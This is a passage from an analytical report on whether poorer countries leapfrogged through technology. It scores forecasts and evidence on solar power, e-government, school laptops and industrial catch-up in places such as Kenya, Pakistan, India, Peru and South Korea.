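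The trial may have been too short to show slower gains, but the more obvious reason is that people received very little power, with the offer adding only about an hour to an hour and a half of electricity a day. A system that powers two lights can't run a sewing machine or a mill, so there was no strong reason to expect new businesses.

Michael Grimm and colleagues tested an even smaller kit in Rwanda, in a study also published in 2017. They gave a randomly chosen half of 300 rural households a 1-watt panel with a lamp, a phone charger and a radio. Those households spent significantly less on energy, mainly kerosene and disposable batteries, and there were some signs of better health and easier housework. In a later experiment, published in 2020, Grimm and another team sold solar kits to Rwandan households to measure how much they would pay. Households were willing to spend a substantial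 part of their budget on the kits, but not enough to cover the cost, and longer payment periods made no difference. This casts doubt on the pay-as-you-go business model, which depends on instalments making kits affordable.

In a 2016 survey of appliances in rural Kenyan homes, Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram found that owners of solar kits mostly ran lights and phones, and wanted televisions, irons and other appliances that the kits could not power. They concluded that home solar was not a substitute for grid power.

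It would be easy to infer that governments should build the grid instead. Their larger experiment, published in 2020, makes that doubtful. In 150 rural communities in western Kenya, they offered randomly chosen groups of households a grid connection at different prices:

| Price of a connection | Share who took it |
|---|---|
| Free | 95% |
| 171 dollars | 24% |
| 284 dollars | 7% |
| 398 dollars (the official price) | 1% |

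Connecting many neighbours at once made each connection cheaper to build, but it still cost far more than the households appeared to think it was worth. Follow-up surveys over the next two to three years found no meaningful improvements in income, health or children's test scores. Many newly connected families used very little electricity because they couldn't afford appliances.

In these studies, neither a solar light nor a grid connection made poor rural families noticeably richer. Grimm's team concluded that off-grid solar is the better way to reach many people in most of rural Africa, because it costs much less, and that governments should concentrate the grid in more prosperous areas. One objection is that a grid also supplies factories, hospitals and towns, whose gains a household survey does not measure. A grid may pay for itself mainly through those users, and a country that skipped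 it would miss those gains.

### Did poorer countries grow with less energy?

A broader kind of energy leapfrogging involves efficiency. Today's poorer countries can buy refrigerators, cars and light bulbs that use far less energy than those available when rich countries had similar incomes, so one might expect their economies to grow using less energy than rich countries did. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Leapfrog or Backfire?*, the economist Arthur van Benthem recalls that when he worked on the long-term scenarios team at the oil company Shell, the team assumed this would keep China's energy use growing more slowly than that of rich countries during their own development.

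Van Benthem later tested the assumption in *Energy Leapfrogging* (2015), using data on energy use, prices and income in 76 countries. He estimated the income elasticity of energy demand, the percentage by which energy use rises when income rises by 1 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.9, a country whose income doubles uses about 87 per cent more energy. Leapfrogging should show up as lower energy use at a given income, a lower elasticity, or both. Van Benthem found neither in today's poorer countries.

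The machines had become more efficient, so something must have cancelled out the saving. *Energy leapfrogging or not* (2015), a post on Stochastic Trend, an energy economist's blog, reports van Benthem's suggestion that much of the reason is what people buy. A family with the income of a British family in 1950 can now afford an air conditioner or a motorbike, which few British families had then. The move of heavy industry from rich countries to poorer ones may also contribute. The blog also points out that the relationship between energy use and income per person is nearly constant across countries, which leaves little room for leapfrogging.

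Van Benthem's data come mostly from before solar power was cheap. The test measures how much energy countries use, not whether it comes from coal or sunlight, so a country could fail it completely and still skip coal.

### The forecasts that were too low

Forecasters overestimated solar kits, but the best-known forecasts of ordinary solar panels were far too low. In 2010 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected 180 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide by 2024. The world passed that level in early 2015 and had around 1,900 gigawatts by the end of 2024, more than ten times the projection. It installed another 664 gigawatts in 2025 alone, according to pv Europe's *UN report*.

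Year after year, the IEA typically projected that annual solar installations would stay flat or grow slowly, but they kept accelerating. Solar panels become roughly 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling of the total ever produced, and lower prices bring more buyers. A forecaster who underestimates sales in one year therefore also overestimates the price in the next. The IEA has replied that its scenarios describe where existing policies lead and are not forecasts. That is a fair description of the method, but governments and investors commonly used them as forecasts.

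Most of the early growth was in rich countries and China, so the IEA's error was not about leapfrogging. It still mattered to poorer countries because it made cheap panels seem further off in time than they were. WIPO's average lag of 56 years for solar power reflects the same long wait for cheap panels, which ended quite suddenly.

### Pakistan's panels

Pakistan imported 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, twice as much as in 2023, and became the world's third-largest importer, according to a report by its finance and climate ministries covered in Geo News' *Pakistan becomes world's third-largest importer of solar panels* (2026). That was about 70 watts per person in one year. Low-income countries have 33.6 watts of renewable capacity of all kinds per person, accumulated over decades.

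The ministries attribute the surge to high electricity prices. In the 2010s the government had contracted for more power stations than the country needed, promising to pay owners for their capacity whether or not it used the electricity. It fixed much of that cost in dollars, so the payments rose sharply when the rupee lost a large part of its value after 2021, and electricity bills rose with them. In 2023 the price of Chinese panels roughly halved because manufacturers had built too many factories, and a panel then paid for itself in a few years.

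Government planning had little to do with the spread of solar in Pakistan. *Pakistan's solar revolt* (Geo News, 2026), an opinion article, credits households, farmers and businesses, and *When distributed solar meets a centralised power system* (Husein, 2026) names consumer economics as the driver. Farmers used panels to run irrigation pumps in place of diesel or expensive grid power, and factories used them to cut their bills. Tenants and families without savings could rarely do the same, because a system needs a roof and has to be bought up front. In November 2026 the government was seeking finance for household solar, and a minister said households had in effect created a decentralised generation system (*Pakistan seeks financing for household solar revolution*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

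Official figures for rooftop solar miss most of these panels. Bilal (2026), in *Pakistan’s Solar Boom Reaches 7,000 MW*, reports that rooftop capacity had grown about 37-fold in six years to almost 7,000 megawatts by June 2026. Pakistan imported about 25,000 megawatts of panels in 2023 and 2024 alone. Some may still be in warehouses, but many must be on farms, factories and houses whose owners never registered them to sell power to the grid.

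The grid's finances suffer because most of its costs don't fall when customers buy less electricity. Suppose a company has fixed costs of 1 billion rupees a month and sells 50 million kilowatt-hours, so it must recover 20 rupees of those costs on each one. If solar power cuts its sales by a fifth, this rises to 25 rupees. The higher price gives more customers a reason to buy panels, and those who cannot buy them pay more. The Friday Times' *Pakistan’s Solar Boom Is Moving Faster Than Its Power Grid* (2026) describes this pressure on prices.

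Net metering made it worse, because a household that sends spare power to the grid at noon gets a credit for about the same amount of power in the evening, and so pays little towards the power stations and lines it still depends on after dark. The energy ministry estimated that net metering had moved 159 billion rupees of costs on to other customers in 2024. The government has been moving to net billing, under which the grid pays owners less for their surplus than it charges them for power. Solar owners have kept exporting, and *Pakistan's Solar Expansion Keeps Breaking Records* (Gardezi, 2026) found that net-metered electricity in May 2026 was among the highest on record.

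Lower payments for power exported to the grid may also push people to buy batteries and use the grid even less. For now, most solar owners need it at night and in cloudy weather. Pakistan had built its grid long before the solar boom, so its experience is better described as a partial retreat from the grid than as skipping it. About 11 million people there still had no electricity in 2024.

### Africa's imports

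Africa may be following Pakistan. The energy think tank Ember counted about 15 gigawatts of Chinese solar panels shipped to the continent in the year to June 2025, 60 per cent more than in the year before. Outside South Africa, where power cuts had already caused a rush in 2023, imports had almost tripled in two years. But 15 gigawatts is only about 10 watts for each of Africa's roughly 1.5 billion people, a seventh of Pakistan's imports per person in 2024.

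Some of the buyers resemble those in Pakistan. ESMAP and GOGLA report that solar generators (battery units charged by panels) have become an important power source for businesses in Nigeria and South Africa, where the grid often fails. Customs data record panel imports but not who installed the panels.

Sales of solar kits have picked up too. GOGLA's *Record Sales Highlight Off-Grid Solar’s Critical Role in Electrification* reports that 10.2 million were sold in 2025, nearly 10 per cent more than in 2024, with sales of home systems up 48 per cent. Subsidies helped. Kenya, Nigeria and Zambia accounted for 47 per cent of the home systems sold in sub-Saharan Africa. Most countries in West and Central Africa, where many of the people without electricity live, have small markets that are not growing.

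### Scores on the four tests

Like Safaricom's 1999 forecast of phone subscribers, the IEA's projection passes the arrival test but was a poor estimate, because the outcome was many times higher. Nobody seems to have made a prominent dated forecast of Pakistan's solar boom, so its arrival can't be scored.

| Test | Solar kits and mini-grids | Rooftop panels behind the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Fail. The 2016 forecast was about two years early on the broadest count and about four times too high on the narrowest. The 2018 forecast and two company pledges also missed. Forecasts for 2030 are open | No forecast to score for Pakistan. The IEA's world figure passes, but was far too low |
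| Skipping | Partial. About 65 per cent of kit users had no other supply, but Bangladesh's solar villages moved to the grid when it came | Fail. Most buyers in Pakistan had a grid connection, and most kept it |
| Use | Fail. Most kits supply Tier 1 or less, and Tier 5 is 685 times Tier 1 | Partial. Owners can run air conditioners and pumps, but poorer households rarely own panels |
| Benefit | Partial. Families in India and Rwanda spent less on fuel, and the Indian trial found no wider gains | Partial. Owners cut their bills, while customers without panels pay more of the grid's fixed costs |

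## Did e-government let weak states skip paper bureaucracy?

E-government has rarely let a weak state skip paper bureaucracy. Nearly every government now has a website and computerised records, but the online services that work best depend on registers, identity documents and offices that already existed. In many poorer countries, staff still fill in paper forms as well as using the software.

### A government without queues or bribes

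E-government means using computers and the internet to run the state and deliver its services. Around 2000, supporters hoped it would let poor countries bypass offices that were slow, distant and often corrupt. infoDev, a World Bank grant programme, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, made this case in *The E-Government Handbook for Developing Countries* (2002). They wrote that e-government could be "a revolutionary advance" if people in badly run countries could get government information without travelling to an office, queueing or paying a bribe. They reported that toll collectors in the Indian state of Gujarat had taken bribes to let overloaded lorries through, until an automatic system trebled revenue and paid for itself in a year.

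They also praised Gyandoot, a network of village internet kiosks in central India. Two years later, Simone Cecchini and Monica Raina found that few villagers used the kiosks and the poorest hardly used them at all.

The handbook's promise had no number or date, so it is closer to a slogan than a forecast. infoDev and the Center for Democracy & Technology also said that e-government was no panacea. We can still check whether online services replaced the paper office.

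Mobile phones made the idea more attractive. *Advancing Technological Diffusion in Developing Countries*, Brookings' account of a 2014 meeting, explains that leapfrogging appeals most where the existing service is worst, because the new technology seems to avoid the government failures that spoiled the old one. Mobile operators could work without the state telephone company, but a tax website still needs a tax office, and officials still have to keep records, check applications and issue permits. Participants agreed that leapfrogging cannot make up for weak institutions and a lack of skills.

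Some officials had warned of this at the start. A working group with members from Brazil, India, Tanzania and other countries wrote in the Pacific Council on International Policy's *Roadmap for E-government in the Developing World* (2002) that e-government was "not a shortcut to economic development, budget savings or clean, efficient government". The warning ran against the interests of two of the report's sponsors, Microsoft and Oracle, which sell software to governments.

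### The stages poor countries hoped to cut short

Karen Layne and Jungwoo Lee's *Developing fully functional E-government* (2001) described the best-known sequence of stages, based on American experience. An agency begins by cataloguing, or putting information and downloadable forms online. At the transaction stage, people can renew a licence or pay a fine on the website. Vertical integration then connects local and national offices that do the same job, so that a licence issued in one town appears in the national database. Horizontal integration connects different departments, so that someone who moves house has to tell the government only once.

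infoDev and the Center for Democracy & Technology used three phases, called publish, interact and transact, and said a country need not finish one before starting another. That is true, since a government can take online payments without first inviting comments on draft laws. But it saves little work, because the hard part is getting offices to keep accurate records and share them. Both models start with an agency that already has records worth putting online. A weak state may not have them, and no stage in either model produces them.

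### How many projects failed?

The most quoted failure rates come from Richard Heeks, who estimated in *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (2003) that about 35 per cent of e-government projects in developing countries were total failures, 50 per cent partial failures and 15 per cent successes. In a total failure, the agency never used the system or abandoned it immediately. In a partial failure, the system missed major goals or had serious unwanted effects. In a success, most of the groups involved reached their main goals without such effects.

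These figures are much rougher than they look. *Success and Failure in eGovernment Projects* (2011), a copy of the web page for Heeks's project, gives them as approximate and mentions more than thirty commissioned case studies. Masiero, in *The Origins of Failure*, says that they rest on survey data, which depend on when and where they were collected. Neither source describes a random sample of projects, and the bias could go either way, because researchers may prefer to write about disasters while agencies prefer not to report them. A University of Manchester briefing called another of Heeks's figures, that up to 80 per cent of public-sector computer projects fail, a "guesstimate".

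Reported results from Africa were worse, but the evidence was thin. Heeks (2003), in *eGovernment in Africa*, reports a survey of 11 projects with two total failures, nine partial failures and no successes. If the true success rate were 15 per cent, a sample of 11 would include no successes about one time in six, so the survey is consistent with the wider estimate but only weak evidence for it. Heeks also cites a 1992 review of World Bank-funded computer projects in African governments, which found that almost all were partial failures, often because they worked at first and then lapsed.

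Heeks also used a strict definition of success. A new accounts and personnel system at Ghana's Volta River Authority might have counted as a success under a looser one, since most managers in the finance department liked it, but he called it a partial failure because some junior staff resented it and refused to use it.

Projects in rich countries also fail often. Heeks estimated that a fifth to a quarter of information-system projects there were total failures, according to The Communication Initiative's summary of an earlier paper. The largest example was probably Britain's £12.4 billion programme to computerise its health service. The University of Manchester's *eGovernment Failure and Political Timescales* classed it as a partial failure and said people might judge it a success some years later. Instead, the British government announced in 2011 that it would dismantle the programme.

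*Digital government in developing countries*, by Córdova and Peixoto, reports a similar figure from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2016*, that fewer than 20 per cent of digital government projects succeed. The agreement with Heeks is only weak confirmation, because so few studies existed that both figures may draw on some of the same ones.

Nobody seems to know whether the rate has improved. Masiero found no newer data, but thought that governments were abandoning fewer systems and that the more common problem was now systems that people used but that did not achieve their purpose. She studied software for managing ration cards for subsidised food in the Indian state of Kerala, where she interviewed 126 people in 2011 and 2012. The software had many users but did not meet its objectives. Even among the mostly rich countries of the OECD, only one in four systematically evaluates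 whether finished digital projects delivered what they were meant to, according to Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation*.

### Why ambitious projects were riskier

Heeks attributes failure to the gap between what a system's designers assume and what its users do. He scores the gap on seven dimensions, including information, technology, skills, and people's objectives and values. In one East African fisheries ministry, designers built a system to supply scientific information for planning, but senior officials ignored it because they made decisions through informal contacts and personal politics. By contrast, a council intranet in Johannesburg succeeded. It used mostly existing equipment, gave staff information they wanted and had the support of senior politicians.

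Any useful project has some gap between the new system and existing practice. Heeks argues that a bigger change promises bigger gains but raises the risk of failure, and the 1992 review found that ambitious or complex projects failed most. This is a serious problem for leapfrogging, because skipping the paper office means attempting the largest possible change in the places with the least money to lose.

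Powerful people may also prefer the paper system. A municipal government in southern Africa introduced a digital land licensing system but never used it, largely because powerful groups were profiting from the existing licensing process. Ghana's customs service adopted UNCTAD software that assumed a habit of compliance that did not exist there. Only a tiny minority of departments used it, and tax evasion continued.

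Cost savings were doubtful as well. Heeks estimated that average public-sector wages in Africa were a tenth or less of those in the West, while computing cost two to three times as much. Relative to wages, computing was therefore at least 20 to 30 times as expensive in Africa.

Many failures had more ordinary causes. Kissaka and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that the most common were poorly specified requirements and poor project management. Those problems occur everywhere, though a country with few experienced project managers will have more of them.

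### Did poorer countries catch up in the rankings?

The United Nations has scored its members' e-government since the early 2000s and has published a survey every two years since 2008. Its E-Government Development Index runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of three parts:

EGDI = (online services + telecommunications + human capital) / 3

In the UN's 2003 e-government survey, Africa's average score was 0.246, or 61 per cent of the world average of 0.402. Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026) reports that the world average rose from 0.6382 in 2024 to 0.6675 in 2026, while Africa's rose by 10.5 per cent. Africa's average was 0.4247 in 2024, so it is now about 0.47, or 70 per cent of the world's. Africa's average has therefore risen relative to the world's since 2003, but the gap in points has widened from 0.16 to 0.20. The comparison is rough because the UN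 has changed what it counts several times and rescales the scores in each survey.

The least developed countries improved their average e-government score by 16 per cent between 2024 and 2026, but about 87 per cent of Africans still live in countries below the world average. Only three African countries rank above Tunisia, which rose 21 places to 96th, according to La Presse de Tunisie's *Gouvernement numérique* (2026).

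One widely repeated figure exaggerates the progress. The United Nations reported that the share of the world's people living in countries below the world average for digital government fell from 45.0 per cent in 2022 to 22.4 per cent in 2024. Most of that change came from India, which has more than a sixth of the world's population and moved from just below the average to just above it. By 2026 the number of people in countries below the average had risen by 53 million.

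The index is also a poor measure of whether services work. The telecommunications part covers measures such as mobile subscriptions and internet users, and the human capital part is mostly about literacy and schooling. A country that scored 0.75 on both and had no online services would get 0.50 overall, which would put it in the UN's "high" group. For the online part, assessors record which features government websites offer, but they do not check whether a permit arrives after someone applies, how long it takes or who asks for money along the way.

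The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked chatbots about 20 public services in 166 countries and sent automated agents to navigate government websites. Countries' UN scores predicted the quality of the chatbots' answers well, but the agents' success much less well. Agents' difficulties with a site may differ from citizens', but the result suggests that a high score is weak evidence that a site is easy to use.

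### What the successes already had

The most admired systems began with much of the old bureaucracy in place.

| System | What was already there | What people could skip |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia's X-Road and digital identity (from 2001) | A population register, near-universal literacy and banks with online customers | Older government computers and most office visits |
| India's Aadhaar (from 2010) | Voter cards, ration cards and other documents | A single national identity card on paper |
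| Kenya's eCitizen (from 2014) | National identity cards, M-Pesa and staffed service centres | Paying in cash at a counter |
| Ukraine's Diia (from 2020) | State registers, chip-based identity cards and widespread smartphones | Carrying paper documents and some office visits |

Estonia has the best claim to have leapfrogged. After it regained independence in 1991, it had few old government computers to replace and could build on the internet almost from the start. Under its X-Road system, each agency keeps its own database. An office that needs a fact from another agency sends a signed request and receives only that fact, and the request is logged. Estonia came second in the UN's 2024 e-government ranking (United Nations, *Denmark, Estonia and Singapore top the 2024 UN E-government ranking*, 2024) and remained in the top ten in 2026. But it had only about 1.4 million people, and although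 it skipped a generation of computers, it kept its existing records, including a register that officials trusted and that already gave people personal identification numbers.

Ukraine's Diia is a phone app that shows a driving licence or passport and lets people apply for services. It fetches the information from state registers through a data exchange modelled on X-Road. After a cyberattack on those registers in December 2024, many Diia services stopped until officials restored them.

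Kenya's eCitizen brings together thousands of government services, and people usually pay by phone. Many use it with help from a cybercafé or a government service centre. Heeks predicted in 2003 that most Africans would need such go-betweens. Office clerks have not entirely disappeared, and some customers now pay a café owner for help that a clerk used to give.

Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, is the largest attempt to quickly build identity records that a state lacked. It gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. A shop or bank can send the number and a fingerprint to a central database, which confirms whether they match. The system has issued more than a billion numbers and made it cheaper to open the bank accounts on which India's UPI phone payments run. But government figures for mid-2015 showed that only about 0.03 per cent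 of those enrolled had joined without existing documents, by having an approved person vouch for them. Aadhaar mostly let computers check identities that people could already prove.

Aadhaar can also shut out people entitled to help. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied this in an experiment covering 15 million recipients of subsidised food in Jharkhand, a poor Indian state. The state introduced fingerprint checks at ration shops in randomly chosen areas first. The checks alone did not reduce theft, and they made food slightly harder to collect. Households that had not previously registered an identity number received 10 per cent less food. When the state later used the transaction data to decide how much grain to send to shops, theft fell sharply, but so did the amount of food that genuine recipients got.

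The Indian authorities reply that shops may not turn people away when a fingerprint fails and must accept another proof of identity. This is a weak answer, because the experiment measured what happened to households, and shopkeepers did not follow the rule. The same three economists' earlier trial in Andhra Pradesh, which covered 19 million people, provides a better defence. Biometric payment cards, issued by the state under a separate scheme, made wage and pension payments faster and reduced theft without reducing access. The results probably differ because officials ran the two schemes differently and the kind of theft was different. Fingerprint checks can stop people from claiming someone else's wages, but not shopkeepers from giving genuine customers too little rice.

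### Computer records beside the paper

Government software has spread very widely. The World Bank finds that countries at all income levels have management information systems, which are databases for tasks such as managing taxes, budgets and staff records, but that their use is often patchy. Some offices keep a parallel paper process, complete only part of the electronic form or enter the same thing under different codes. As a result, records are missing more often for some places and people than for others.

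Systems that connect agencies are rarer. Lower-income governments are much less likely than richer ones to use digital identity, payments or data exchange in their AI projects. The United Nations University's *UNU-EGOV Contributes to Global Discussion at GovTech Maturity Index 2025 Launch* reports that citizen engagement is the weakest area in the World Bank's index of government technology.

Governments in poorer countries also seldom know how well their AI tools work. In the World Bank's survey, 80 per cent of low- and lower-middle-income countries had no way, or only a basic way, of evaluating them. The sample was just 24 countries, and the question did not cover older software.

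Good evaluations of older systems found narrower gains than the handbook promised. Oyebola Okunogbe and Victor Pouliquen randomly offered firms in Tajikistan help with filing taxes online. Firms that filed online spent about five fewer hours a month on tax. Average bribes and tax payments did not clearly change, but the effects on two groups of firms were opposite. Firms likely to have been evading tax paid about twice as much tax, probably because they could no longer make deals with inspectors, while firms unlikely to have been evading paid less tax and fewer bribes.

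Online bidding for public works has had mixed effects too. Sean Lewis-Faupel and colleagues compared places in India and Indonesia that adopted it at different times. Governments did not pay lower prices, but roads were better in India and projects had shorter delays in Indonesia. Both studies support the claim that computers can weaken a corrupt official's position, but in both, a functioning office still assessed the tax or inspected the road.

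### Scores on the four tests

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Not scored | The forecast had no number or date. Websites and record systems have reached countries at every income level |
| Skipping | Mostly fail | Estonia skipped old computers, but all four admired systems relied on existing records or documents, and many offices still run paper in parallel |
| Use | Fail | Poorer governments use their systems unevenly and connect them less often. Africa's UN score is about 70 per cent of the world average |
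| Benefit | Partial | Heeks counted roughly 15 per cent of projects as successes. Trials found less bribery among some firms in Tajikistan and less theft in Andhra Pradesh, but some people in Jharkhand lost food |

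## What became of the forecasts for school laptops and new factories?

The best-known forecast for school laptops was more than thirty times too high, and pupils who received a laptop learned no more than those who did not. Microelectronics helped a handful of countries, mostly in East Asia, build world-class factories, as optimists in the 1980s had hoped. Firms there usually learned step by step. South Korean firms also made some leaps, however, and Chinese carmakers have since made a larger one.

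### A hundred million laptops

In January 2005 Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed a 100-dollar laptop for schoolchildren in poorer countries. His non-profit organisation, One Laptop per Child (OLPC), would sell the laptops to governments, which would hand them out like textbooks. According to *One laptop per child* (Kraemer, Dedrick and Sharma, 2009), OLPC expected to ship 100 to 150 million by the end of 2007. In a Carnegie Council lecture later in 2005, Negroponte spoke of making as many as 200 million in the second year, when the whole industry was making just under 50 million laptops a year. By mid-2006 the target was up to 150 million by 2008 (Education Week, 2006).

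The manufacturer had made 370,500 laptops by the third quarter of 2008. According to One Laptop per Child's *The OLPC Wiki*, now an archive, the project eventually supplied laptops for more than 3 million children. That was about 3 per cent of the lowest forecast, and it came years late. The total still falls short of the forecast when other companies' laptops are counted. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean, the region that took most of OLPC's laptops, gave public school pupils nearly 10 million laptops of all makes between 2006 and 2012.

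The plan depended on two numbers that were badly wrong. Negroponte told his audience that even the poorest country spent about 200 dollars a year on each child's education, so a 100-dollar laptop that lasted five years would take a tenth of the budget. The laptop actually cost almost 200 dollars, and *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012) cites spending of about 48 dollars a year on each primary pupil in low-income countries. At 40 dollars a year, the laptop would have taken more than 80 per cent of that budget, before any spending on repairs, electricity or training.

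Brazil, Libya and Nigeria each showed early interest in a million laptops, but none bought that many. OLPC at first refused to sell fewer than a million at a time, then cut the minimum to 250,000 and finally dropped it. Meanwhile, the chipmaker Intel launched a rival laptop, the Classmate, and won over Libya by donating some laptops and training teachers. In Xconomy's *One Laptop Per Child CEO* (2014), OLPC's chief executive, Rodrigo Arboleda, maintained that the organisation had met its goals and complained of unforeseen opposition from commercial firms. That opposition was real, but it explains who sold the laptops better than why governments bought so few. Kraemer and colleagues give OLPC more credit for pushing computer makers to produce cheap small laptops.

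OLPC was supposed to let poorer countries skip the slow work of training teachers and improving schools. "It's not about training teachers. It's not about building schools," Negroponte told a conference in 2007. David Cavallo, OLPC's education chief, hoped these countries would "jump into a new educational environment". Negroponte and his colleague Seymour Papert believed that children learn best by making things on a computer and teaching one another.

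### What the laptops did in Peru

Peru bought more of the laptops than any other country, and its government let researchers test them in a randomized trial. Cristia and colleagues studied 319 small primary schools in poor rural areas. A lottery had assigned 209 of them to receive a laptop for every pupil and teacher, and the other 110 to go without. The researchers surveyed both groups after about 15 months.

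| Measure | Schools with laptops | Comparison schools |
|---|---|---|
| Computers per pupil | 1.18 | 0.12 |
| Pupils who used a computer at school in the past week | 82% | 26% |
| Pupils who used a computer at home in the past week | 42% | 4% |

The laptops arrived and children switched them on, but the average score in maths and language was only 0.003 standard deviations higher than in the control group, with a standard error of 0.055. A gain of up to about 0.11 standard deviations is still plausible, which would move a pupil in the middle of a class of 100 up by about four places, but a much larger gain is unlikely.

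How pupils used the laptops may help explain this. According to the computer logs, they spent much of their time on word processing, the calculator, games, music, and recording sound and video. The laptops had little software for maths or Spanish, and teachers had no clear instructions about which programs suited which lesson. Pupils did not read more, although each laptop held about 200 books and only a quarter of comparison pupils had more than five books at home. Hardly any of the schools had internet access.

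The researchers found some evidence of better general reasoning, equal to about five months of a child's normal development, but the result was not statistically robust. Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues (2017) called the evidence inconclusive in the final version of their paper.

Fifteen months may be too short to judge the laptops, since teachers need time to work out how to use a new tool. The follow-up by Cueto and colleagues tested this objection in 531 schools, using records up to 2019. VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), an article on the study, reports that 296 of the schools were in the laptop group. Second-grade test results between 2009 and 2016 showed no improvement with time, and the study rules out average gains above 0.05 standard deviations. Pupils who had the laptops were no more likely to finish secondary school or enrol at university, and slightly fewer moved up a grade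 each year. The follow-up also did not reproduce the earlier hint of better reasoning.

The government began giving some laptops to comparison schools in 2011, which weakens the test. But the results were the same for older pupils, who went through school when the difference between the groups was larger. Teachers with laptops were 35 percentage points more likely to have had training, yet their digital skills did not improve. Pupils became much better at using OLPC's laptop, slightly better at using an ordinary computer and no better at using the internet.

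Uruguay gave each pupil a laptop and, unlike Peru, put wireless internet in every public school. Yanguas (2020), in *Technology and Educational Choices*, compared pupils of different ages, some of whom had left school too early to benefit. Access to computers rose a great deal, but young adults had not completed more schooling, and the gap between public and private school pupils remained. This comparison gives weaker evidence than a lottery would, because other things may have changed between age groups.

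In Paraguay, Morgan Ames found that two-thirds of the children hardly used their laptops and that most of the others mainly played games. Souter (2021), who summarises her research in *Inside the digital society*, adds that the local charity had to install electricity and train teachers before the laptops were of any use.

Computers can help pupils learn when somebody organises the teaching around them. Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian ran a lottery for free places at after-school centres in Delhi, where software adjusted its questions to each pupil's level. After four and a half months, the winners were 0.37 standard deviations ahead in maths and 0.23 ahead in Hindi. The centres also provided small-group teaching and extra hours of study, so the gains cannot all be attributed to the software.

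### Village computer centres and online courses

Shared computer centres were the more modest plan for places where nobody could afford a computer. In the early 2000s a coalition led by the agricultural scientist M. S. Swaminathan called for a "knowledge centre" in every Indian village, more than 600,000 of them, by August 2007. India missed that date by a wide margin. Michael Best and Rajendra Kumar studied a network of village internet kiosks in the state of Tamil Nadu and found that many soon closed for lack of income and technical support. Kiosks with properly trained operators lasted longer.

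India's government later supported a different kind of centre, where a local operator uses the computer for customers, filling in applications, printing documents and taking payments. By the mid-2020s there were more than 500,000 of these centres, close to Swaminathan's number but over fifteen years late. They work more like government counters than places to learn.

In 2012 Sebastian Thrun, founder of the online course company Udacity, told *Wired* magazine that in 50 years only ten institutions in the world would be delivering higher education. Nobody can test that forecast until 2062, but the early users of online courses were mostly not the people the courses were meant to reach. Ezekiel Emanuel reported in *Nature* in 2013 that almost 80 per cent of one university's online students in Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa came from the richest and best-educated 6 per cent of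 the population.

Registrations then grew enormously. By the end of 2024 Coursera, the largest provider, had more than 160 million registered learners, many of them in India and other poorer countries. But Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente analysed six years of Harvard and MIT courses and found that only about 3 per cent of those who signed up in 2017–18 completed their course, and that most of the growth in registrations had come from rich countries.

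### Did microelectronics let newcomers leap ahead?

Writing mainly about microelectronics, Pérez and Soete argued that a new technology opens a window of opportunity for latecomers. Others feared the opposite, that robots would make cheap labour worthless and bring factories back to rich countries. Neither prediction included a number or a date.

Hobday (1995), in *East-Asian Latecomer Firms*, examined how firms in South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore learned electronics. Most began by assembling simple, mature goods to a foreign company's design and under its brand. Later they designed the products themselves, still for the foreign company's brand, and eventually some sold under their own names. Samsung, for example, was making microwave ovens for General Electric before most Americans had heard of it.

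Foreign buyers brought firms customers in rich countries and sent drawings, specifications and engineers to make sure the goods were good enough. Firms therefore left research until last, whereas firms at the frontier usually start from an invention. Hobday saw this as long and painstaking learning rather than leapfrogging. This pattern is closer to Pérez's point that newcomers can enter when a technology is mature than to leapfrogging when a technology is new.

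Taiwanese firms tended to take the stages in order, while some large Korean groups launched their own brands before they were good at design. By 1998 Samsung was the world's largest maker of DRAM, the main type of computer memory chip, according to *Institutions and knowledge* (2018).

Lee and Lim (2001), in *Technological regimes, catching-up and leapfrogging*, found three patterns in six Korean industries:

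| Pattern | Industries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the leaders' path | Consumer electronics, personal computers, machine tools | Firms made established products more cheaply |
| Skipped part of the path | Memory chips, cars | Samsung entered with the 64-kilobit chip, skipping smaller ones. Hyundai developed engines with electronic fuel injection, skipping the carburettor |
| Took a new path | Mobile phones | Korea adopted a digital standard called CDMA while most countries chose other systems |

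Three things helped make the leaps possible. First, the target was predictable. Each generation of memory chip held four times as much as the last, so Samsung knew years ahead what it would have to make. Second, Korean firms could get foreign knowledge. Samsung licensed its first chip design from the American firm Micron, and a Korean state laboratory developed CDMA phones with Qualcomm, also American. Third, firms had some protection against failure. Samsung lost heavily on chips in the mid-1980s but survived because it belonged to a large, diversified group, and the government reduced the risk in mobile phones by choosing CDMA for the whole country.

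Korean firms later used the move from analogue to digital television to catch up with Japanese ones. Lee, Lim and Song (2005), in *Emerging Digital Technology as a Window of Opportunity and Technological Leapfrogging*, present this as another case of leapfrogging. But the Korean firms had been making analogue sets for decades, so they already had experience of making televisions when they skipped a generation of product. Cohen and Levinthal's point about prior knowledge fits these cases well.

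Korea is also the country that researchers study because it succeeded. Brazil tried to take the same opportunity by reserving its small-computer market for Brazilian firms, a policy it wrote into law in 1984. The firms made computers that were expensive and behind the latest models, and Brazil ended the protection in the early 1990s.

### China's electric cars

China's car industry is the strongest recent case of overtaking. In 2025 carmakers in China sold about 16.5 million electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles, including exports, nearly half of all the vehicles they sold, according to the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers. China's BYD sold 2.26 million fully electric cars that year, compared with 1.64 million for America's Tesla. Electric cars are also much more common in China than in richer markets. In 2024 they made up almost half of new car sales in China, about a fifth in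 the European Union and a tenth in the United States, according to the International Energy Agency.

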